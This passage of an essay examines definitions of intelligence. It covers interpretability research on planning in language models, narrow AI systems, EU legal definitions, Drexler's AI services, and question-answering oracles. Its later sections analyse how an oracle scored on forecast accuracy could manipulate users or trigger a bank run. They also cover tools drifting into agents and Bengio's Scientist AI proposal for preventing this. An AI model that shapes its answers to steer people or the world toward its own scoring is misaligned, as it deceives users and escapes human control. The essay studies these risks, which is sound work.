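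Chen's main objection is that prediction alone doesn't account for intelligent behaviour. Foreseeing that you will be late doesn't by itself give you a reason to walk faster. If two people both predict rain and only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under a prediction-only definition. Weather and earthquake forecasting systems would count as intelligent too. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately "and to benefit from that prediction".

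The umbrella example works only if the person without the umbrella wants to stay dry and can't get from "it will rain" to "take an umbrella". That person would lack something that prediction doesn't provide, and Chen is right to want a definition that covers it. But the person may not mind getting wet, or may be just as able to stay dry and not have bothered. In either case, the two people have the same capacity and differ in their goals or in whether they used that capacity.

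His remedy reintroduces goals, since whether someone benefits depends on what is good for them. It is also narrower than a goal-based definition, because a doctor who predicts the course of a disease and saves a stranger has achieved a goal, but the patient gets the benefit.

### Evidence of planning in language models

In its basic training, a language model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. If prediction and planning were entirely separate abilities, we would not expect this training to produce a planner. Models can plan openly by writing out steps before they answer, but it is harder to find out whether they also plan internally, before any of the plan appears in the text.

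Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for internal planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released by Anthropic in 2024. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the rhyme with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before choosing a word that rhymes.

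To see what the model was doing, the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of it using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote about a "powerful habit" instead. They then suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" at each position in the text in turn. This changed the last word only at the line break.

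The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like a" before the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word in 70 per cent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

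This is strong evidence of planning in the examples studied, because changing the supposed plan changed the whole line, but it is weaker evidence about how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model sometimes improvised. They also say that the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The model is proprietary, so outside researchers have had to study other models.

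In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected the output only at the very end, so the model had apparently improvised. The same model did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task, which required sorting pairs by their second element, a feature for the index "1" was already active when the model wrote a comma several steps earlier. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

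In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. The model must represent a future word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the same representation must cause it to write something earlier that prepares for the word. They explain that finding information about a future word isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer could probably read later numbers from its internal state, but continuing the pattern takes no plan.

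A simple case is completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In the Qwen-3 family, the version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) usually wrote "an", while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made correct uses of "an" less likely. In couplets, by contrast, Hanna and Ameisen could push the larger models towards a new rhyme, but the models rarely wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. They seemed to look back for the rhyme only near the end of the line.

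Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) reach a more positive conclusion from tests of 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's internal state at the end of a couplet's first line, using the average difference in that state between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and the second line usually took the new rhyme. They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining text. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already favored that rhyme.

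Neither test fully rules out improvisation. In most of the models, the intervention worked only on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's representation may just change the rhyme sound that the model later retrieves from it. Shared subject matter could also explain part of the second result, because a first line that ends in "night" is likely to lead to a second line about darkness.

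In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested separately whether information about the rhyme was present at the line break and whether the model used it. They found such information in the largest models of three families, including one with 70 billion parameters. They then replaced the model's internal state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly, switching to the other rhyme in up to 63 per cent of lines. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes the same distinction between present and used information for future events in stories.

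Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to find Anthropic's result in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the internal state at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. When he added a feature for a rhyming word there, the model nearly always wrote that word as the first word of the line. He calls this a "boundary condition" on the original finding, not a refutation, since his models were far smaller and his tools coarser.

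Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes are therefore good evidence that training on text can produce a network that picks a target and writes towards it. They are weaker evidence of planning in the full sense, which involves comparing alternatives. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but nobody has shown that the model worked out where each would lead and chose the better line. Sion looked for signs of unchosen alternatives in a model's internal state while it chose between routes in simple symbolic worlds. In the best-controlled test, a program that had to identify which of two unchosen routes continued was right 52 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The program might have missed a representation that was there, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignored those routes.

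Hanna and Ameisen suggest that internal planning may be slow to develop because, during basic training, the model always continues from the correct text rather than from its own output. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" by choosing "an", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, so poor preparation affects what it writes next. This may put more pressure on it to plan.

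## Narrow systems

A narrow system, such as Deep Blue, AlphaGo or the protein predictor AlphaFold, performs well in one domain and fails outside it. Such systems create a dilemma for goal-based definitions. If intelligence requires achieving many kinds of goal, a chess engine that can beat every living person has no intelligence. If one kind is enough, a thermostat may have some, since it reliably brings a room to a set temperature.

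Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue to the bee, which builds only hives, and the beaver, which builds only dams, because each works in a single domain. A person who watches both animals can learn from each, and might build a dam with a honeycomb structure to make it stronger. Yudkowsky adds that Kasparov could have kicked the computer off the table if the rules had let him win by any means. Deep Blue could not have foreseen or resisted this, because its model of the world contained only a chessboard.

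### How much range intelligence needs

One way to resolve the dilemma is to count a system as intelligent only if it can achieve goals in enough different domains. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition does roughly this by requiring that optimization be "cross-domain". Genewein and colleagues do the same for superintelligence, so AlphaFold doesn't qualify as ASI however well it predicts protein structures.

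The threshold is hard to place because people are specialised too. Yudkowsky accepts that every mind works in some domain, and that humans are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) collects evidence that even experts are narrower than they look. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and expert radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting.

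These findings concern the skills people have at a given moment, though. A neurologist can retrain as a cardiologist, but Deep Blue could not have learned Go, however much chess it played. This suggests basing the threshold on the ability to learn. But Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. A threshold based on learning would exclude a brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form long-term memories, though we would still call the scientist intelligent. It would also exclude any AI system whose developers stop training it before release.

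McCarthy, and Legg and Hutter, treat intelligence as a matter of degree, so it isn't strange to say that a thermostat has a tiny amount of it. It is harder to decide how to weigh the range of tasks a system can handle against its skill at particular ones. Universal intelligence ranks Deep Blue below a very simple learning program, but someone who cares more about skill could reasonably reverse the order.

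We can also describe intelligence relative to a domain, such as by calling a system highly intelligent at chess. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in their 2025 material. If Anyone Builds It says that Stockfish, its example of a steerer, works "in the narrow domain of chess", where a human opponent can stop it only by turning it off. Turning it off, like kicking the table, is an action outside the game. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition made range a condition of intelligence, but in the 2025 account a system can steer superbly without it.

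Almost anything can master a small enough domain. Even a stopped clock does so if it only has to tell the time at ten past four. We therefore have to consider how much a domain demands. Suppose a thermostat can sense only "too cold" or "too warm", and can only turn the heating on or off. It could follow four possible rules, of which one is right. A random choice would be right a quarter of the time, so the right rule counts as 2 bits of optimization power. Now suppose a chess player must find the only adequate move among 30 on each of 40 turns. Random play would succeed once in 30⁴⁰ games, so success counts as about 196 bits. Bits are an imperfect guide to difficulty, but they distinguish these two cases.

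The three answers treat common narrow systems as follows:

| System | With a threshold | As a matter of degree | Relative to its domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Not intelligent | Low | Far above any human at chess |
| Image classifier | Not intelligent | Low: it handles varied pictures but only assigns labels | High for pictures like those it trained on |
| Recommender system | Not intelligent | Low: it serves varied people but only chooses what to show them | High or low, depending on the goal |
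| AlphaFold | Not intelligent | Low | Very high at predicting protein structures |
| Thermostat | Not intelligent | Close to zero | Perfect at a trivial task |

A threshold puts all five in the same category, so it can't be used to compare them. The domain-relative answer is the most informative, but it requires us to name a goal as well as a domain. For example, a video site's recommender may be excellent at keeping people watching but poor at finding videos they are glad to have seen. High performance in one domain is also no evidence of what a system could do in another.

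### What AlphaFold brings about

AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional positions of a protein's atoms from its amino acid sequence. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. A protein's shape strongly affects what it does, and determining it by experiment can take months or years.

AlphaFold changes very little by itself. It produces a file containing a predicted protein structure, but it doesn't fold the protein, test a drug or treat a patient. Whether it has achieved a goal depends on whose goal we mean.

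The goal might come from training, when developers adjusted AlphaFold's network to reduce the difference between its predictions and structures scientists had already measured. If the goal is an accurate structure, AlphaFold achieves it for a very wide range of proteins, including many it never saw in training. Legg and Hutter's formal theory can easily describe this, with the sequence as the observation, the predicted structure as the action, and its accuracy determining the reward. But the finished program receives no reward when a biologist uses it. Drexler makes the same point about systems trained by reinforcement learning, where rewards shape a skill but play no part in its later use.

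The goal might instead be the user's. A biologist may want a molecule that disables a parasite's protein. AlphaFold predicts the protein's structure, but the biologist chooses the protein, decides whether to trust the prediction and runs the experiments. Another user could use the same prediction to make a toxin more effective, so the user's goal is not a fixed property of AlphaFold.

Or perhaps AlphaFold has no goal and just turns sequences into structures, as a calculator turns sums into answers. Kenton and colleagues' test supports this view. If laboratories began to throw away every protein whose structure AlphaFold had predicted correctly, its predictions would stay the same, because the finished network doesn't respond to what its outputs cause. But if the developers had rewarded mirror-image structures during training, training would have produced a network that output mirror images.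 AlphaFold therefore passes the test when considered together with its training process, as the thermostat did together with its designers.

AlphaFold seems best described as having a great capacity to produce accurate structures and no goal of its own. Its wider effects depend on people, so if we measure those effects, we are measuring a person with a tool. A chess experiment shows why it is hard to separate the person's contribution from the tool's. In 1998, Kasparov organised a tournament in which people played with computers as partners. According to Kilov, he drew 3–3 there with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 in ordinary chess a month earlier. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

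The computers had apparently helped his opponent more than they helped him, so what a tool adds depends on who uses it. AlphaFold adds more to the abilities of a biologist with a laboratory than to those of a historian. Testing AlphaFold only on predicting protein structures avoids this problem, but we couldn't infer from its score how many diseases it will help to cure.

A telescope also lets its user achieve more, but people don't call it intelligent. McCarthy's phrase "the computational part" helps distinguish it from AlphaFold. A telescope supplies observations, while AlphaFold does computation that a researcher would otherwise have to do or replace with experiments. AlphaFold can therefore supply part of the intelligence needed to achieve a goal without having that goal.

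### How legal definitions include narrow systems

Lawmakers have to decide which systems to regulate, and most systems in use when they began were narrow. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs. These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act uses almost the same wording, but includes autonomy and possible adaptation after deployment in the main sentence of the definition.

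Neither definition requires a system to have several objectives or to be good at achieving any of them, so a narrow system can qualify. A system that only predicts, such as AlphaFold, can also qualify, because its output can influence an environment if a chemist acts on it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) distinguish explicit objectives from implicit ones. Developers encode explicit objectives directly, for example as an error to minimise. People can deduce implicit objectives from a system's behaviour or underlying assumptions, an approach close to Dennett's intentional stance. The guidelines also separate a system's internal objectives from its intended purpose. A company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its purpose is to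 help a department do its work. Whether it serves that purpose also depends on the documents, the instructions for use and the rest of the department's workflow. We can distinguish AlphaFold's accuracy from its usefulness to a biologist in the same way.

The Commission relies on the word "infers" to exclude simple devices. The definition leaves out systems that only follow fixed rules written by people, as well as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's temperatures. By this reasoning, an ordinary thermostat is not an AI system, though the Commission doesn't discuss thermostats.

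Under the rule about inference, the European Commission counts spam filters and image classifiers that learn from labelled examples as AI systems. But it suggests that a chess program may fall outside the definition if it uses minimax, which chooses the move with the best result against the opponent's strongest reply, and scores positions by rules that it did not learn from data. Deep Blue worked largely in this way. Modern versions of Stockfish score positions with a trained neural network, so they have a better claim to be AI systems. The two programs may therefore differ in legal status because of how they score positions, regardless of how well they play. The Commission's guidelines leave the boundary unclear, since they elsewhere list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques.

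These definitions would be poor measures of intelligence, but they don't have to rank systems. The Commission expects that the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act. Its guidelines also state that AI systems "are not passive" and actively affect their environments, which fits some narrow systems badly. AlphaFold meets the Act's wording, that outputs "can influence" an environment, more easily than it meets this explanation.

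### Combining many narrow services

A large collection of narrow systems might be able to do everything that a single general system could. Eric Drexler developed this idea under the name Comprehensive AI Services.

A service is a task that a system performs for a client. In translation, for example, the system receives a text, and the task ends when it produces the translation. Drexler argues that a translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, yet use that knowledge only to translate the text it is given. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without having broad goals.

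Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that AI could provide this as a service too. He pictures possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles. When a request falls into a gap, a development service builds a new system to fill it, so the first request takes much more time and resources than later ones. Software could represent each task and each service as a list of numbers, with similar ones close together, and send each task to the nearest service. Online shops already match customers with products this way.

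Companies work in a similar way. A chemical firm needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, finance and customer relations, but no single employee has to master them all. Drexler also argues that a system of services need not behave like a single agent with one utility function, since its parts can compete and criticise each other's work. People could then have the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent that pursues an open-ended goal.

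Arguably, a collection of narrow AI services meets the definition of intelligence even if no single service does. *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, Shah's summary of Drexler's report, describes the services together as generally intelligent. Legg and Hutter's theory assumes nothing about what is inside an agent, so we can treat the services as one agent and score their combined output. Drexler would probably accept this, since his report's subtitle is the same phrase that Shah uses as a title. The remaining dispute is whether the collection would pursue a goal of its own.

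In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) expects that a system of AI services would behave much more like a single agent than Drexler thinks. If one AI service gives better strategic advice than a chief executive can, and another carries it out, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. Its owners might then combine the services into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous. Even if every specialist service has a limited task, the service that coordinates them needs a broad understanding of the world and may have to carry out long plans.

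Ngo also doubts that every task can be divided neatly among separate services. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Engineers could let the parts learn their own roles, but people might not understand the result. Ngo adds that we could call each lobe of a human brain a service, and the combination would still be dangerous in all the usual ways.

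A collection of narrow parts can have general capacity even if Ngo's objections hold, since they concern how the collection would behave and whether it could compete with unified agents. Whether that capacity serves one goal or many depends on what coordinates the parts and who instructs it.

### Services since the spread of AI agents

AI agents built from language models have made Drexler's proposal more concrete. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent for the hypothesis that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them generally intelligent alone. In one example, a group of agents writes a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second to find market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth to write code that analyses the trends, and then combines the results.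 Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to encourage such arrangements, since a cheap specialist is often good enough for a routine job.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network has become a patchwork AGI when it routinely solves problems that no member could solve alone, in enough areas of thought. This applies the threshold answer to a group, so it also leaves open how many areas are enough. People can be members too. If the AI agents set the objectives and hire humans only for narrow jobs, such as work that requires hands, they would still count the network as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The person would then be a narrow tool for the AI agents, as AlphaFold is for the biologist.

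*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) defends a version of this approach as more attainable and sustainable than building one model that covers every subject. Its specialists would have to cover enough domains, resolve their conflicts and pass structured information to one another. But Genewein and colleagues find that specialisation in current groups of AI agents is often superficial. The agents are frequently copies of one general model with different instructions, and the group benefits mostly from their working in parallel. So far, Drexler seems to have been more right that work would be divided among systems than that those systems would be specialised.

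Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that a true collection of specialists would not be intelligent, because intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, a single idea that applies to gravity, electric charge and sound, which they contrast with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators". Kilov replies that people seldom meet this standard. In one experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but only 3 of 15 participants found it when nobody told them that the story was relevant.

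Kilov concludes that if we call human experts intelligent, we should be willing to say the same of an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules. A goal-based definition supports this conclusion because it measures what a system achieves, not how elegantly it does so. A task that none of the modules was built for is a harder test. In another version of the experiment, every participant solved the tumour problem after being told to use the story as a hint. To match people's range, an archipelago would need a comparable way to apply its existing abilities to problems outside its modules' specialities, or a development service that could build a new module in time.

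### Serious harm from narrow systems

A narrow system can do a great deal of damage. The European Commission gives the example of recruitment software that recommends candidates, and notes that recommendations become decisions if an employer applies them automatically. If many employers use the same faulty system, it can keep the same people out of many jobs, even though it only ranks applications. Drexler includes addictive applications among the risks of AI services, and warns that these services could also give more power to people who intend harm. A program that only designs molecules might help someone make a poison, even if it scores close to zero on universal intelligence.

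The amount of harm a system does depends on what people connect it to, how widely they use it and what they want from it. Narrowness provides one protection, because a recommender can't anticipate or resist an engineer switching it off. This protection is limited, since the engineer usually works for the company that profits from keeping the recommender on.

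## Oracles and other systems that only answer

Researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle. An oracle that could answer any scientific question correctly would seem extremely intelligent to most people, even if it never started a conversation, ran an experiment or tried to change anything. But if intelligence is the ability to bring about outcomes that fit a goal, this oracle seems to have hardly any, since it only produces text on a screen.

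People can be in nearly the same position. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of locked-in syndrome, which leaves someone conscious but almost completely paralysed. The paper describes such a person as possibly very intelligent but without "affordances", its word for the actions open to an agent. Few people would say the paralysis had made the person less intelligent.

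Legg and Hutter set aside intelligence "in an abstract sense", with no objective, because nobody could observe it. But anyone can observe the oracle's intelligence by asking it a question. Legg and Hutter also have doubts about tests that consist only of questions. W. D. Smith had proposed giving an agent a series of computer-generated problems, scoring its answers, and treating the running total as its intelligence. Legg and Hutter object that the environment in such a test is passive, and that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". The oracle is an insightful spectator, so anyone who accepts their definition has to explain why it seems so intelligent.

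### Answering as an action

One explanation is that answering is an action. Legg and Hutter's formal theory can treat each answer, like each of AlphaFold's predictions, as an action and give a reward when it is correct. A series of questions is then one of the environments that universal intelligence averages over. Even people with locked-in syndrome can often act in a narrow way, by using eye movements to spell out words.

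In Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, the test-taker continues sequences of letters, and the designers calculate how complex each sequence is. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it interleaves letters going backwards one at a time with letters going forwards two at a time. Legg and Hutter regard their measure as extending this kind of test from passive environments to active ones, in which the agent's actions affect what happens next.

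Even if any output can count as an action, the definition still excludes some things. A machine that answers at random will earn few rewards, and a stone, which has no outputs, will earn none. But the definition no longer distinguishes the driver from the passenger, since a passenger who correctly forecasts the arrival has also achieved a goal.

The oracle would also do badly in environments where nobody asks it anything. Suppose it is in a locked room with a key under the mat, and gets a reward for leaving. It might be able to work out where the key is, but since nobody has asked, it does nothing and gets no reward. Counting answers as actions therefore gives the oracle credit for answering, but not for everything its knowledge would make possible.

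### Plans that somebody else carries out

A short program could use the oracle's answers to steer a robot out of the room. It would describe what the robot's camera sees, ask the oracle which movement is most likely to lead to an open door, send the answer to the robot's motors, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn their own proposed question-answering system into an agent this way, by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting back what happened. Genewein and colleagues report a theoretical parallel in recent results showing that AIXI's predictive part could in principle do most of AIXI's work.

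This suggests that the oracle is intelligent because of what it could bring about if someone asked it for plans. The definition measures capacity, which an oracle still has when nobody consults it, just as a driver asleep in a parked car still has the capacity to drive. It's less clear whether the results would be the oracle's achievements or those of the person who used it.

Oracles that are never wrong can differ greatly in how much work they leave to their users. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 molecules will cure a disease. If an oracle can only answer whether a particular molecule works, the user will need about half a million questions on average. If it can also answer whether the right molecule is in a given group, the user can halve the list each time and finish in 20 questions. If it can answer "Which molecule works?", one question is enough, and the user only has to choose the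 goal.

We can estimate how much the oracle and the user each contribute by changing one and keeping the other the same. If two beginners relay an oracle's chess moves and both beat a grandmaster, the skill is the oracle's. If two biologists use the same oracle and one makes far more discoveries, that biologist deserves some of the credit for the questions they asked. Getting its goal from the user shouldn't count against the oracle, because a tester supplies the goal in any test of capacity.

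The oracle's capacity depends on what carries out its plans. A plan might need a laboratory that the user doesn't have, or decisions made faster than the user can consult the oracle. A fair comparison between two oracles would give both the same users and equipment, just as a fair comparison between two people would give them the same budget.

### Steering one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that superhuman prediction takes planning, so they doubt that a very good predictor could be purely passive. Predicting part of the physical world may require discovering the equations that govern it, which may involve designing an experiment, starting to build the apparatus, and changing the plan on realising that it needs stronger magnets. Even choosing what to think about, and in what order, takes strategy. If they are right, an oracle that answers hard scientific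 questions already steers towards goals.

Experiments involve steering the world, but the oracle could tell people which experiment would settle a question and let them decide whether to run it. It couldn't delegate its own reasoning in the same way. In the theoretical paper *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, Wang (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, checks its partial results and revises its plan, even if it has no access to anything outside itself. A user who sees only the final answer may be unable to tell whether the oracle did any of this.

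An oracle that steers its reasoning aims at a correct answer, and it can do this without preferring one state of the outside world to another. Mistakes in steering reasoning are also usually easier to recover from than mistakes in steering the world. Wang notes that after a wrong answer from a simple oracle, one can usually just ask another question, whereas an action that changes files or a database can make the goal impossible to reach.

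Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about how powerful predictors are likely to work, so it doesn't settle whether something could be intelligent without steering. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. A similar table of scientific answers would do no planning when someone consulted it, but would give the same answers as the oracle. Legg and Hutter would judge such a table by its performance. Under a goal-based definition, we can call the table intelligent only if we count its answers as achievements or consider what people could achieve with them. The second option seems better, because it explains why an oracle that can design a cure is more impressive than one that only knows the answers to a quiz.

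### The debate about tool AI

If an oracle can have so much capacity without acting, perhaps people could build advanced AI that only gives advice, and do the acting themselves. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called MIRI. He thought MIRI had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent".

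Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores each possible route on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice, and nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking the route. A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, according to the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. Since programmers can keep these steps separate in most software, Karnofsky expected they could do the same in a general AI.

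Karnofsky distinguished tools from the oracles that MIRI had discussed. Some of those oracles were agents with their own aims, and people hoped to control them through confinement. Others were agents designed to want to give helpful answers. Karnofsky's tool has no wants, so he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people, although it might misunderstand a question.

Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was summarising the calculation. If someone asked Deep Blue why it recommended a move, a complete answer would be a tree of billions of positions. If a more advanced system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to check even that the protein would fold as predicted. To be useful, the system would need a rule for choosing among many possible explanations. If that rule is to bring the user's beliefs closer to the truth, the system is already choosing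 its outputs for their effect on a person.

A commenter on Karnofsky's critique had shown how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will soon die whatever they do. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer scores perfectly on accuracy and price, because the prediction came true and the disease is gone at no cost.

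This objection applies to systems that tailor their explanations, and it becomes more serious as their advice gets harder to check. It doesn't apply to Google Maps, which displays routes in a fixed format and doesn't predict how each driver will respond. Karnofsky's distinction is sound for the software he described, but he assumed that a much more capable system could also explain its advice without steering its users, and his examples don't show that.

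They also disagreed about what people would choose to build. Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI because most software already worked that way. Yudkowsky pointed out that much software acts without a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix by itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because asking a person would take too long or add too little. The writer Gwern Branwen went further in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would also become better at thinking. What to compute and which data to learn from are also decisions, and a system can get better at making them through trial and error.

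Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. He proposed that a tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could stop reviewing some kinds of recommendation once experience showed that the reviews were unnecessary. This is sensible, but each review that people drop makes the tool more like an agent. Genewein and colleagues expect economic pressure to favor agents too. They accept that superhuman performance may not require an agent, but think the AI systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous.

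### Forecasts that affect what they predict

An oracle can influence the world even if people review every plan it suggests, because they also respond to its predictions. Genewein and colleagues point out that a question-answering system in a world that persists between questions is an agent whose actions are texts. If it aims to minimize its future prediction errors, it has an incentive to make the world more predictable and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

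For example, suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the forecast is 99 per cent, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure becomes 99 per cent. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average logarithmic score is −0.33 for the first and −0.06 for the second, so the oracle gets a better score by starting a bank run. The logarithmic score rewards honesty only when forecasts don't affect what they predict.

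Genewein and colleagues mention "myopic" AI, which aims only at immediate or short-term rewards, as a possible way to make systems safer. Such a system may have less reason to accumulate resources or avoid being switched off. But myopia doesn't solve the bank problem, because an oracle that aimed only to maximise its score on the current forecast would still do better by forecasting 99 per cent.

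Whether an oracle tends to cause the events it predicts, such as bank runs, depends partly on how developers train it. If they train it on a fixed archive of past events, nothing it predicts during training can change the archive, so training doesn't reward it for influencing events. But if they train it on the scores of its published forecasts, or keep whichever version has the best record after release, they will favour versions that make their own predictions come true, possibly without intending to.

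An experiment could help distinguish the two kinds of oracle. Suppose the developers stop showing the forecasts to depositors and tell the oracle so. A high forecast can no longer cause a run, so an oracle that had been choosing its forecasts to improve its score should switch from 99 to 10 per cent. But a switch wouldn't prove that the oracle had been choosing its forecasts that way. An honest oracle might also change its answer if it had predicted a run for another reason, such as earlier forecasts having already frightened people.

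### Scientist AI

Bengio and his collaborators have tried to design a predictor that does not choose its answers for their effects. Their 2025 paper identifies three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. They argue that an AI needs all three to pose the loss-of-control dangers the paper describes. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, so they can call an oracle intelligent without considering what it brings about. Under a goal-based definition, the oracle instead has a large capacity, few ways of acting and no goal of its own.

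Bengio and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. They don't consider a program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs to be goal-directed if its training rewards only accurate probabilities. If its developers give the cat category twice as much weight for reasons unrelated to accuracy, the program has a preference. A chess program also has one because it favours winning over losing.

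The proposed system, called Scientist AI, has two parts. The world model generates possible explanations of the available data. The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It has no lasting goals and does not carry over its internal state from one question to the next. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system by Lu and colleagues, has a similar name but automates research, including running experiments.

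To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if the AI didn't exist or its answers had no effect. For the bank, this would give the 10 per cent forecast. But people respond to real forecasts, so an epidemic forecast that leaves out the precautions it will prompt may turn out far too high.

A later paper from LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, instead lets the Predictor consider the effects of publishing each forecast (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*). It could therefore report that the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing after one announcement and a 99 per cent chance after the other. Separate code, which people can inspect, would decide which forecast to publish using explicit criteria such as avoiding harm. Somebody would still have to choose those criteria, but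 the choice would no longer be hidden inside the forecast.

The training must also be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers evaluate the Predictor against a fixed set of data and never reward it or choose between versions of it based on what happened after people saw its answers. They may add later events to the data for a new round of training, but only as facts for the Predictor to explain.

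Another problem is that a system trained to continue human writing may also learn to imitate the writers' goals. Bengio and colleagues would rewrite most texts as records of who said what, so "Red is the best color" would become a statement that a particular person said so. The Predictor would infer whether a factual claim is true, taking into account whether its truth would help explain why the person made it. It should then answer a question about whether a drug works by estimating the facts rather than imitating what people usually say.

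The Predictor can answer a question directly or by way of intermediate statements that another component, the Explainer, suggests. Suppose it gives a drug a 60 per cent chance of binding to its target, a 50 per cent chance of working if it binds and a 5 per cent chance of working if it doesn't. By the law of total probability, the drug's overall chance of working is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 per cent, so a direct answer should also be 32 per cent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains that without this agreement, the answer depends on how someone breaks up the question. The Scientist AI training would penalise such inconsistencies.

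The paper also proves an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. It groups possible Predictors by how well they do on the training objective. If R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could raise that share, then the probability is at most C × R. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in any group is dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a million.

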